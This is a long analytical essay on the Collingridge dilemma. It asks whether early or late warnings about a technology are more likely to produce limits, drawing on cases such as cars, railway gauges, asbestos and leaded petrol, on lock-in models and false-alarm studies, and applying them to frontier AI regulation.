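# Does an early warning about a technology do more to limit it than a late one? The Collingridge dilemma and frontier AI

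## What the Collingridge dilemma says and what counts as an early warning

The Collingridge dilemma is that a society can control a technology early in its life, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but by the time people know the harm, control has become slow and costly. It is named after David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University in Birmingham, who described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Policy writers still use it to discuss when to regulate technologies, including frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on the global governance of AI, draws on it to discuss when to act.

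Under the Collingridge dilemma, someone who warns about a technology before anyone sells it has little evidence, though rules would still cost little at that stage. Once millions of people have bought the technology, a person giving a warning has the evidence but faces opposition from the firms and customers who would pay for a change. Which of the two is more likely to get a limit is a historical question that Collingridge's argument does not settle.

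### The argument of 1980

Collingridge worked on the theory of decisions before he turned to technology. His thesis, *The fallibilist theory of value and its application to decision making* (1979), adopted Karl Popper's view that no scientific theory is ever proved and that good theories are those that have survived criticism so far. Collingridge thought that any decision, likewise, may turn out to be wrong. The 1980 book used topical cases. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists them as nuclear power, the main sources of air and water pollution, and a longer history of the car. McEvoy (1979) also thanked Collingridge for supervising a thesis on policy towards lead in petrol.

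The argument starts from two conditions, which Croy (1996) sets out with page references in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology to prevent them. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. At the start, people can change the technology but know too little about its social consequences to justify doing so. Later, when people can see what the technology does to society, control "has become costly and slow" (p. 19 of Collingridge's book).

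Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, leaded petrol or what cars would do to social life. Chesterman (2023) recounts in *When to Regulate AI* that a British Royal Commission studied the risks of motor cars in 1906 and saw the dust they threw up as the chief danger. Transport now produces about a quarter of all energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and efforts to cut these emissions meet economic and political resistance.

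Croy points out that Collingridge never stated the dilemma as a strict argument, and supplies one. People try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences or by reacting to them as they appear. Prediction is unreliable, and by the time consequences appear the technology has become rigid, so control fails either way. This version is tidier than the original, but it also makes a stronger claim, since Collingridge wrote only that control is difficult and sometimes impossible.

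### Entrenchment, control cost and corrigibility

Three of his terms are useful for comparing technologies.

A technology is *entrenched* when other technologies, firms, users or armed forces have adjusted to it, so that changing it is costly. Russell and Williams (2002), in *Glossary*, credit the concept to Collingridge and use *entrenchment* for both this state and the process that leads to it.

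*Control cost* is the cost of applying a remedy once a decision about a technology proves mistaken. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) takes this definition from page 33 of the book. A passage that Croy quotes from page 38 uses the same term for the cost of keeping a technology flexible. The two costs can move in opposite directions, since a builder who spends more on flexibility at the outset should spend less on corrections later. The page 33 sense is the one that matters for warnings, because it covers the cost of a late limit.

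*Corrigibility* is how easily people can correct a decision about a technology after they find an error. A decision is highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage that they can repair quickly and cheaply. (AI safety researchers use the same word for a different idea, an AI system's acceptance of correction from its operators.) Genus and Stirling distinguish corrigibility from controllability, which is how well, cheaply and promptly a society can steer the whole course of a technology. For example, a regulator might easily recall a car with bad brakes but have no practical way to make a country less dependent on cars.

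### Why Collingridge did not think control was hopeless

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, present Collingridge as a critic of his own dilemma. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that he did not read it as proof that nobody can control technology. Sollie, in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, argues that it is not a dilemma at all.

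The record since 1980 also gives reason not to despair. Parson finds that the United States and other industrial democracies have cut many old environmental burdens and controlled many new risks, often by catching up late. For example, they put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. Parson cautions that this refutes only the most extreme version of the dilemma, and that catching up counts as success only where no sudden collapse or irreversible loss occurs during the delay.

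Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can reverse, rather than relying on better forecasts. Under standard decision theory, a government lists the possible outcomes of each choice, assigns each a probability and picks the choice with the best expected result. Collingridge thought this impossible for a new technology because nobody can list all the possible outcomes. He called choosing in that situation deciding under ignorance, as opposed to deciding under risk.

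*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) lists prediction, alongside flexible regulation, as one way out of the dilemma. Researchers would try to work out as early as possible which futures a technology might lead to, with and without rules. Croy thinks Collingridge drew the line between knowledge and ignorance too sharply. The car was new in 1908, but it is less clear that the electric car was new in 1990. Nobody could foresee all the consequences of the electric car, but people could forecast them far better than anyone could have forecast those of the first cars.

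This dispute matters for warnings because a warning is a kind of forecast. If early prediction were as hopeless as Collingridge believed, there would be hardly any well-founded early warnings to study. But Croy's objection seems right, and Parson helps explain why: a new technology can do harm in a familiar way. A new factory process still burns fuel and leaves waste, and chemists and doctors may already know what that waste does to a river or a lung. Liebert and Schmidt add that much modern research has a practical purpose from the start, so people can argue about the purpose before they can predict the side effects.

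Genus and Stirling compared Collingridge's work with the literature on responsible innovation, a field that studies how scientists, funders and firms can take account of the social effects of research. They found that writers in this field often cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his argument, including further obstacles to changing course, such as competition that narrows the options and experts who will not listen to criticism of a favoured technology. Their finding covers one field and rests on critical reading, without a count of citations. It is still a reason for caution when someone appeals to "the Collingridge dilemma" in a policy debate. The dilemma describes a difficulty and does not by itself recommend either acting early or waiting.

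### From a dilemma to a question that cases can answer

Collingridge claims that limiting a technology becomes harder and more expensive as it spreads. This does not imply that early warnings produce more limits. The evidence of harm also usually improves as the technology spreads, which should make a later warning more persuasive, but the growing difficulty and expense of control should make governments less willing to act on it. The dilemma does not establish which effect is larger.

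An early warning is one issued before a technology has an industry, many users or military customers, and a late warning is one issued afterwards. The question for the historical cases is whether early warnings are more likely than late ones to produce limits.

A *warning* is a public or official statement, with reasons, that a technology may cause serious harm. A scientist's private doubts do not count. A *limit* is a rule, an agreement or a sustained practice, such as a voluntary pause that researchers keep to for years, that stops or restricts the development, deployment or use of a technology. Duties to disclose should be counted separately, because a law that makes a company publish its safety tests may be useful but still lets the company develop and deploy the technology.

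Each case also has three dates that are easy to confuse: when someone gave the warning, when researchers showed the harm, and when a limit took effect. Leaded petrol shows how far apart they can be. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned of creeping lead poisoning in the 1920s, according to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Herbert Needleman's results linking lead in children's milk teeth to lower IQ scores began to appear in 1979, according to Sutton's history for *Chemistry World*, and leaded petrol was in use for a century.

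Keeping the dates separate guards against two mistakes. The first is to rely on a count of warnings that eventually led to limits. An early warning has more years in which a limit can follow, so the count will be biased toward early ones. A better measure is how long the limit took and how entrenched the technology was by then. The second mistake is to credit a warning with whatever followed it. When fifty years separate a warning from a limit, the limit may have resulted more from later evidence or a cheap substitute than from the first warning.

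Famous cases also suffer from survivorship bias. People remember the early warnings that came true and tend to forget those that were wrong or were about technologies that never caught on. Any set of famous cases will therefore make early warners look wiser than they were as a group, though it is less clear that it makes them look more effective.

### Five stages of entrenchment

Liebert and Schmidt remark that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. For example, he treats the car of 1908 as a technology at its start, even though cars were already on Britain's roads when the Royal Commission studied them in 1906.

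Others divide the life of a technology more carefully. Brey (2012) uses the philosopher Jim Moor's three-stage model: introduction, permeation and power. In the introduction stage, the technology exists mostly in laboratories and on drawing boards. Brey (2017) separates emerging technologies, still largely in research and development, from entrenched ones such as cars, antibiotics, satellites and nuclear technology. For dating warnings, it helps to have finer steps at the beginning, where many of the interesting warnings fall, and a separate final step for states and armed forces.

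| Stage | State of the technology | A warning at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Idea | People have described it, but nobody has made it work | Early |
| 2. Laboratory demonstration | Researchers have made it work under controlled conditions | Early |
| 3. First product or prototype | Someone has built a version for real use, with few users so far | Early |
| 4. Industry with many users | Firms live off it and large numbers of people use it | Late |
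| 5. Dependence by states or armed forces | Governments or militaries rely on it and would struggle to replace it | Late |

On this scale, the car in 1908 was around stage 3 and moving toward stage 4. A weapon may never pass through stage 4, because its only customers are armed forces. A warning about a weapon is late once a military has begun to buy it, even if no civilian has seen the weapon.

The stages are only a rough guide to how hard a technology is to control. A widely used product with a good substitute might be easier to limit than a prototype that every military wants.

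A technology can also be at different stages in different uses. Fertility clinics have screened embryos for inherited disease for decades, but *The Science Fiction Science Method* describes them as only beginning to offer parents a choice of specific traits. A warning about screening for disease would now be late, while a warning about choosing traits could still be early. This is normal for a general-purpose technology, so asking whether a warning about "AI" is early makes little sense without specifying the use.

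People who have thought about timing tend towards one of three positions. The first is that warnings and limits should come early, because a technology becomes too hard to control once people depend on it. The second is that governments should wait for evidence of harm, because early limits rest on guesses and may block something useful. The third is that timing matters less than military utility (the advantage that armed forces expect from a weapon, rightly or wrongly), the availability of substitutes, and how easy the technology is to control.

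## The case for warning early: limits become costly once people depend on a technology

The case for early warnings rests on the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, that controlling a technology becomes costly and slow once people depend on it. Its strength depends on how fast the cost rises. If the cost rose gently, a government could wait for evidence of harm and impose a limit later at little extra cost. Early warnings matter most if the cost rises steeply, or before the evidence arrives, and there are several reasons to think that it often does.

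### Collingridge's obstacles to control

Entrenchment is the best-known obstacle Collingridge described, but Genus and Stirling point out that he also described competition, dogmatism among experts, a "hedging circle" in planning, and scale.

Railway track is a simple case of entrenchment. The engineer George Stephenson took his gauge, the distance between the rails, from the horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle where he had learned his trade. More than half of the world's railway routes still use that gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches, although most engineers have usually favoured a wider one. None of the original equipment is still running, but Puffert explains in *Path Dependence* that wheels and track have to fit each other, and railways almost never replace both at once. Spain chose a different gauge from France and has kept it because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

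Competition makes things worse because firms or countries racing each other on one technology stop looking at the alternatives. During the Cold War, for example, the United States adapted a submarine reactor cooled with ordinary water and rushed it into civilian use, because demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear power mattered more politically than finding the best design. Engineers then gained most of their experience on this "light-water" reactor, which made it the sensible choice for the next power station too. Britain and France spent 15 years promoting a rival cooled by gas. They sold the last one in 1967, and by the end of 1975 light water dominated the world market, according to a history quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. Robin Cowan, whose work Puffert summarises, thinks other designs might have turned out better with the same amount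 of development.

As for dogmatism, Collingridge thought experts tend to be too optimistic, partly because large organisations and governments commission their work. When a few experts dominate a field, one person's error can also set policy. He called this the "Kehoe problem", after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. A late warning can draw on more evidence, but by then many of the people best qualified to judge that evidence may owe their careers to the technology.

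The hedging circle is less familiar. Suppose planners expect demand for electricity to grow and fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they build more power stations than they are sure to need. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more electricity. Demand then grows as forecast, and the planners conclude that they were right and plan the next round the same way. Saving energy looks risky to them because the only mistake they count is failing to meet forecast demand. Anyone who then proposes a limit will be told that society plainly needs the power stations, even though the stations helped create that need.

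The last obstacle is scale. Collingridge looked for four signs that a technology would be inflexible:

- a long lead time between the decision to build and the start of operation
- large individual units
- capital intensity, meaning that much of the cost comes before any benefit
- dependence on specialised infrastructure

He applied these signs to nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. Each sign raises the control cost differently. When lead times are long, builders may start several more units before the first one reveals a mistake. When units are large, builders have few chances to learn and each error is big. Money spent on construction cannot be recovered when a plant closes, and specialised infrastructure may have no other use. Builders choose these features because they often make a technology cheap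 to run when all goes well.

The four signs are useful for early warnings because they are visible in a technology's plans. People can see that mistakes with a technology will be expensive to correct without predicting what harm it will do. They can look for the signs in a plan for an AI data centre as easily as in a plan for a dam. This partly answers the objection that early warnings are guesses, although a warning that something will be hard to change is less alarming than a warning that it will poison people.

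### How a small early lead becomes expensive to reverse

The economist W. Brian Arthur explained why changing course can become so much harder as a technology spreads. Many technologies become more valuable as more people use them, because manufacturers learn to make them better or because users benefit from having the same thing as everyone else. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

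*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) first set out a model in which two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People choose between them one at a time, in random order. Each person picks whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it.

Suppose half of people are A-lovers, who value A at 10 and B at 6 before anyone has adopted either. The other half are B-lovers, with the values reversed. Each past adopter adds 1 to the value of the technology they chose. If *a* people have adopted A and *b* people have adopted B, a B-lover gets 6 + *a* from choosing A and 10 + *b* from choosing B. So even a B-lover does better with A once *a* − *b* is more than 4. The table shows how this works when 20 people already use B.

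| Users of A | A's lead over B | Worth of A to a B-lover | Worth of B to a B-lover | Subsidy that makes B as good as A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 26 | 30 | none |
| 24 | 4 | 30 | 30 | none (a tie) |
| 25 | 5 | 31 | 30 | 1 |
| 30 | 10 | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| 70 | 50 | 76 | 30 | 46 |

Once A leads by more than 4 adopters, every newcomer chooses A, so its lead keeps growing and B never recovers. This lock-in can happen quickly and by luck. If people break ties by choosing the technology they like better, it takes only 25 adopters on average for one technology to get 5 ahead.

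The subsidy needed to get one B-lover to choose B is the lead minus 4 (strictly, slightly more, to break the tie), which is 1 at a lead of 5 and 46 at a lead of 50. To rescue B, a government would have to pay every newcomer to choose it until the lead fell back to 4. A-lovers would want the lead plus 4, so the average payment would equal the lead. The expected bill is 5 if the government starts at a lead of 5. If it starts at 50, the bill is 50 + 49 + 48 and so on down to 5, which comes to 1,265, or about 250 times as much for a lead ten times as large.

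A tax on A would work like a subsidy to B, so the model also applies to mild limits. A small tax can decide the outcome if it is imposed at the start, but after lock-in it no longer changes anyone's choice. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite should intervene for it at the outset, because under increasing returns "timing becomes all-important". He also said that timing matters little under diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as engineers use up the good dam sites, so it is unlikely to drive out its rivals. The model therefore supports early action only on technologies with increasing returns, so it helps to know which kind a technology is before arguing about when to limit it.

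Technologies that improve quickly with use seem to leave the least time to limit them. *Backing the Wrong Horse*, a dissertation on the same problem, varied how much a technology gains from experience in simulations. Larger gains led to earlier lock-in on average and a higher chance of locking in the worse technology.

A technology may also become hard to change while its industry is still small. According to Arthur, petrol cars gained their decisive edge over steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs happened to be better than the existing steam cars and large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol. Americans had registered only about 8,000 motor vehicles by 1900. If Arthur is right, the choice of petrol, one of the car's most consequential features, was settled a decade before 1908, a date at which Collingridge thought the car was still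 easy to change.

Lock-in is not inevitable, because A and B can share the market if the benefits of popularity level off. The model also leaves out bans. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded only that standard taxes and subsidies have trouble shifting a locked-in technology. A government can still prohibit A, however large its lead, if it is willing to face opposition from the people who depend on it.

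### Technological momentum

Arthur's adopters are separate buyers who never organise, whereas the historian Thomas Hughes studied the organisations that grow up around a technology. In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification, he used the term technological momentum for the inertia that a large technology acquires once it is in wide use. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) notes that engineers and designers have by then acquired specialised knowledge, which adds to the inertia. Hughes thought that people can steer a young technology fairly freely but increasingly have to adapt to it as it matures.

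The concept covers more than machines. In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018) describe an electricity system as including coal mines, power stations and cables, along with the banks that finance them, the regulators, and the universities that train the engineers. If a limit makes a power station obsolete, its lenders may therefore lose money and its engineers may be left with the wrong skills. A limit imposed when the technology was still a laboratory demonstration would not have harmed them.

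London's electricity supply shows how much early rules can affect a technology. From 1882, Parliament passed a series of laws on electricity supply that protected the powers of local authorities, some of which had medieval boundaries. According to Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Chicago had a single system with several large power stations early in the twentieth century, while Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies. British engineers were as well trained as their American and German colleagues, so Hughes attributed the difference to politics.

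As a result, electricity in London was expensive, and Londoners used little of it. The laws were a response to worries about local government, not to a warning that electricity was dangerous. London is good evidence that early rules can shape a technology for decades, but it does not show that early warnings produce such rules, or that the rules will be wise.

Hughes thought that only something as large as a war could break a system's momentum, but Sovacool and colleagues cite other work which found that social movements and regulation, combined with technical change, can alter it significantly. Their examples of large systems that declined include American electric streetcars and British coal. They class both as cases of substitution or transformation, which suggests that a late limit is more likely to work when people have an alternative.

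### Firms, workers and users who defend a technology

An industry that does not exist yet has no employees or customers to oppose a limit. Its inventors and a few investors may object, but they can only talk about benefits they hope for. Ten or twenty years later, opponents of the same limit can point to particular factories it would close and jobs it would eliminate. The people the limit would protect are usually harder to organise, since many of them do not know they are at risk.

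Firms resist change even when the alternative might be profitable. Elmer Sperry, who invented a gyroscopic compass for ships, rarely found an established manufacturer willing to give up a product line it had invested heavily in. According to Hughes, Sperry often had to set up a new company to make and sell an invention. A firm that will not drop a product for a promising new one is unlikely to drop it because of a scientist's warning.

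Industries can also change the law in their own favour. According to a book review published by Resilience, as more cars brought more conflict on the streets, American car companies promoted the idea of "jaywalking" and got penalties for it into city bylaws. The review notes that this moved responsibility for road safety from the driver to the pedestrian. After that, anyone who wanted to restrict cars in cities had to argue against the existing rules as well as the manufacturers.

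British coal wagons are a better-documented case. In the mid-nineteenth century it suited both the railways and the coal mines for the mines to own the wagons. Regulation protected the owners by requiring the railways to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay the owners high compensation. By 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen was mocking the "silly little bobtailed carriages" still in use. Puffert reports the historian Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. But the small wagons stayed in use until the state nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

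Another historian, Van Vleck, has defended the small wagons as a cheap way to make small deliveries, though Scott found that few coal users benefited from such deliveries. If Scott is right, legal rights that had been reasonable in the 1850s held back an improvement for decades. The railways could not bring about the change even though they stood to gain from it, and people harmed by a technology usually have less money and influence than a railway company.

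### Armed forces that plan around a weapon

Arthur's model fits weapons poorly because a weapon may have only one buyer, and momentum fits them better. A military that adopts a weapon trains people to use it, writes plans that assume it will be available and promotes officers who know it well.

Henry Kissinger had complained that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff were slow to respond to new technology. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an American Heritage interview from about 1985, Hughes said he thought this naive because nobody can change a technological structure overnight. His example was Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had to create his own organisation because the Navy's existing ones could not adapt to his plan for a nuclear submarine.

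These remarks are about reluctance to adopt new weapons, but the same conservatism should make a military service reluctant to give up old ones. If so, the best time to warn about a weapon is while most officers are still indifferent to it, before the service has accepted it.

Missile guidance shows how this attachment can form. Hughes describes Donald MacKenzie's research on Charles Stark Draper's laboratory, which designed guidance systems for American missiles. The laboratory pursued the greatest possible accuracy, sometimes at the expense of cost and reliability, partly because its engineers were good at solving accuracy problems. Greater accuracy then influenced what strategists wanted missiles to do. This resembles the hedging circle, with military requirements in place of consumer demand. Once strategists have adopted aims that only an accurate missile can meet, they see a limit on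 accuracy as a threat to national defence, when ten years earlier they might have seen it as a technical restriction.

MacKenzie's research and Hughes's remarks help explain why a military would defend a weapon, but they do not show how often that defense succeeds.

### How common is harmful lock-in?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with a bad technology. Puffert sets out their argument using another example of Arthur's. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. B would be the better choice for everyone after the first 30 adopters, but if each person considers only the current value, everyone chooses A.

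Liebowitz and Margolis reply that a company that owned B could profit by selling it below cost to early adopters and raising the price once B had pulled ahead. Adopters who could foresee B's advantage could also coordinate their choices. And if switching from A to B would cost more than it is worth, staying with A is efficient, even if people wish they had started with B. The real failure would be an inferior technology that people could profitably have replaced but didn't, and in their view nobody has demonstrated one.

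Liebowitz and Margolis seriously weakened the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur had repeated a report that typists were 35 per cent faster on a rival layout, the Dvorak keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that such dramatic claims rested on dubious experiments, and cited studies that found an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent at most. Donald Norman, an expert on ergonomics, estimates about 10 per cent. Even a 10 per cent gain probably wouldn't justify retraining the world's typists.

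Much of this objection doesn't apply to the question of warnings, though. Under the strict definition, given in a reference article hosted by FindLaw, a case counts as lock-in only if a better alternative exists, people know about it, and the costs of switching are not high. But high switching costs are what Collingridge meant by entrenchment. An economist can say that Spain is right to keep its railway gauge today. Collingridge could agree and still argue for raising the issue early, because a different gauge would have cost very little before anyone laid the track.

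The market remedy also depends on someone making a profit from the better technology. This can work when the buyer bears the disadvantages of the existing one, as with a slow keyboard, but it works much less well when other people bear them. Leaded petrol and CFCs (the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer) harmed people who had bought neither, so customers had little reason to pay more for an alternative.

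Puffert replies that many early railway builders wanted to serve local traffic and did not foresee how much traffic would later cross between regions. They could not have avoided a costly mixture of gauges by bargaining with each other, because they did not know there was a problem. This seems right as history, but it weakens the case for early warnings as well as supporting it, because if the builders could not foresee the problem, most of their critics could not have foreseen it either.

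Liebowitz and Margolis also have good grounds for thinking that lock-in is uncommon. The well-known cases come largely from scholars who were looking for it, and Liebowitz and Margolis have their own examples of better software winning markets without trouble. It would be a mistake to assume that every new technology will soon become impossible to change. The case for warning early is most convincing when a technology improves with use or shows Collingridge's four signs of scale, and when people already understand the kind of harm expected.

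## The case for waiting for evidence, and the reply that early limits can be reversed

People who prefer to wait emphasize the other half of the Collingridge dilemma, which is that anyone who writes rules early in a technology's life is guessing about its harms. They can accept that control gets harder later, because they claim that guessing wrong usually does more harm than acting late. Early rules may target the wrong thing, false alarms make people less willing to believe the next warning, and people who use a technology learn things about it that nobody could have forecast.

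### What goes wrong when governments act early

Lawmakers may have chosen the wrong measurement for AI, much as the royal commission of 1906 chose the wrong danger when it worried about dust from motor cars. Some current rules set thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, and these determine how carefully its developer must manage risks. This made sense while developers improved models mainly by using more computing power in training. They have since found that a finished model gives better answers if it does more computing each time someone asks it a question. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this may undermine the thresholds, since a developer can now make a model more capable without crossing them.

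Meckel, Hacker and colleagues (2025), in *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology*, make a similar complaint about the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into fixed risk categories as if people could calculate the risks in advance. Their main subject is quantum computing, where they want regulators to keep revising their estimates as evidence comes in. This objection applies more to rigid rules than to early ones, and a government could meet it with an early rule that is easy to amend.

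An early limit can also push people towards something worse. The risk analyst John Graham argued that precaution stopped the United States from building nuclear plants after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, reply that American utilities had lost interest before the accident. They ordered only 11 nuclear units between 1975 and 1978, because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Graham's example is therefore weak, but the general worry is reasonable.

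The American swine flu campaign of 1976 shows how a government can lose its credibility by responding early. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Many experts also believed that big epidemics came every eleven years and that dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy, and the outbreak fitted both theories. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, saying, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

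About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the campaign in December. By then officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The epidemic never came, and the government lost the public's trust. The press accused it of incompetence, and more than 4,100 lawsuits followed. Yet Hansen and Tickner think that, even in hindsight, vaccinating everyone was not obviously the wrong decision given what people knew in 1976.

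A false warning can do damage even if no government acts on it. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested, from a study of 12 children, that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might be linked to autism. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, but fewer British parents vaccinated their children. People who warn early depend most on their credibility because, like campaigners against a weapon that nobody has used yet, they usually have no victims to point to.

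The internet's first big security failure is an example of learning from use. In 1988, a graduate student accidentally released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and stopped about 10 per cent of the early internet within a day. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), no agency was watching for such an event because nobody had thought it plausible, and the accident led directly to the first computer emergency response team. The Center uses the story to urge governments to prepare for AI accidents before the first one happens, but it can also support waiting. The accident did fairly little damage, people learned about a risk they had failed to predict, and a strict rule in 1985 would probably have addressed some other problem.

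The Covid-19 pandemic, another of the Center's examples, supports the opposite conclusion. The World Health Organization later called February 2020 "a lost month", in which governments were still waiting for clearer evidence as the virus spread. Learning from experience works well when the first harm is small and people have time to act on what they learn.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* proposes experiments in which people try out simulations of technologies that do not exist yet, which might let researchers learn without waiting for accidents. But the difficulties it discusses are a good argument for waiting for evidence, because today's volunteers may not behave like future users, and people predict their own feelings badly even in situations they know well. AI developers have a related problem with products that already exist. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap",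 in which a model's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards.

### Late lessons and false alarms

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has collected the best-known evidence against waiting. Its first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, contained 14 histories of hazards to health and the environment. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that the editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, and what regulators then did and when.

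Some of the delays were very long. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned about asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last common form of asbestos in 1999. Doctors used to give pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. A trial found in 1953 that it did not work, so waiting to restrict it preserved no benefit. American regulators did not advise against using it in pregnancy until 1971, after researchers had linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters.

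The introduction to the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) describes most of the cases in both volumes as "false negatives", where someone gave an early warning and nobody took preventive action. Because the Agency mostly chose cases in which the warning was right, these cases cannot show how often ignoring a warning is a mistake.

The Agency also uses "early" to mean early in the development of the evidence, while Collingridge means early in the spread of the technology. Deane was a factory inspector, so her warning came when asbestos already had an industry. The century that followed is therefore evidence about late warnings in his sense. It supports Collingridge's claim that control is slow once an industry has formed, but it cannot show that a warning in 1870 would have worked better.

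To find out whether governments also take precautions that prove unnecessary, the Agency had invited industry representatives to send in examples, but it received none that it thought suitable for the first volume. For the second, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk was not there.

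| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. The count does show that critics of precaution carelessly chose examples such as second-hand smoke and the hole in the ozone layer. But the 88 cases are a list of complaints, so 4 in 88 is not the rate at which early regulation is wrong. To find that rate, someone would have to list all the early rules, including those nobody complained about, and check how many were unnecessary.

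The count of four also depends on the 32 unsettled cases, and would rise to 36 if every one turned out to be a harmless technology that a government had restricted. Harmlessness is hard to prove. At the time, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category for those that probably do not cause cancer in humans. Hansen and Tickner put genetically modified organisms among the unsettled cases, although the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence in 2016 that foods from the engineered crops then on sale were less safe than other foods.

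When Hansen and colleagues first published the count, Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also disputed the risks they classed as "real". He argued that they sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measurement, or an ambiguous statistical association as a known cause, so a risk that does not exist could be classed as real. Cox seems right that the boundaries are too generous, though nobody could plausibly move acid rain or PCBs (toxic industrial chemicals that persist in the environment) into the last row.

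Only one of the study's four false alarms led a government to hold back a technology by mistake. That technology was food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects with radiation. Two of the others did not limit a technology. One was the swine flu campaign, and the other was a 1971 decision by the US Department of Agriculture to have more corn planted, because officials expected a plant disease to destroy much of the harvest again. The fourth was a duty to disclose, an American rule of 1977 that products containing the sweetener saccharin must carry a warning about cancer. So the study contains almost no evidence, in either direction, about early limits on technologies that turned out to be safe.

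Hansen and Tickner also suggest that over-regulation "can be quickly caught". That is true of the flu and the corn, where the mistake was clear within a season or so. The mistakes over saccharin and food irradiation took much longer to correct. Congress did not repeal the saccharin warning until 2000. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, because animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and only began to approve new uses again in the 1980s. Even so, these delays of 23 and 15 years were short next to the delay over asbestos, and people who could not buy irradiated chicken could still make ordinary chicken safe by cooking it properly.

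One of their explanations for finding so few false alarms is that regulators already go to great lengths to avoid them. American and European agencies have to satisfy courts, cost-benefit rules and the affected industry before they act, which rules out most quick action on uncertain hazards. If so, the count is low partly because governments waited, and it would be a poor guide to how many false alarms there would be if governments acted on early warnings more often.

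### What a pause is worth

An example shows how many false alarms a sensible government should accept. Suppose a new technology has a 0.8 probability of being good, with a gain of 20, and a 0.2 probability of being harmful, with a loss of 100 if nobody ever stops it. If the government allows a harmful technology and stops it after discovering the harm, the total loss is 10 for the damage already done plus the control cost, *c*.

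Allowing the technology is then worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × (10 + *c*), or 14 − 0.2*c*. A permanent ban is worth 0, so the government should prefer a ban if *c* is above 70. If *c* is above 90, stopping the technology would cost more than it would save, so nobody would stop it even after discovering the harm. Allowing it is then worth 16 − 20, or −4, however high *c* rises.

The government can also pause the technology before choosing. A pause reduces the payoff by 3 and gives researchers a one in two chance of finding out whether the technology is harmful. If they find out, the government allows a good technology and bans a harmful one, which is worth 16 on average. If they do not, it makes the better of the two original choices.

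| Control cost *c* | Allow it now | Ban it for good | Pause, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0 | 12 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 90 or more | −4 | 0 | 5 |

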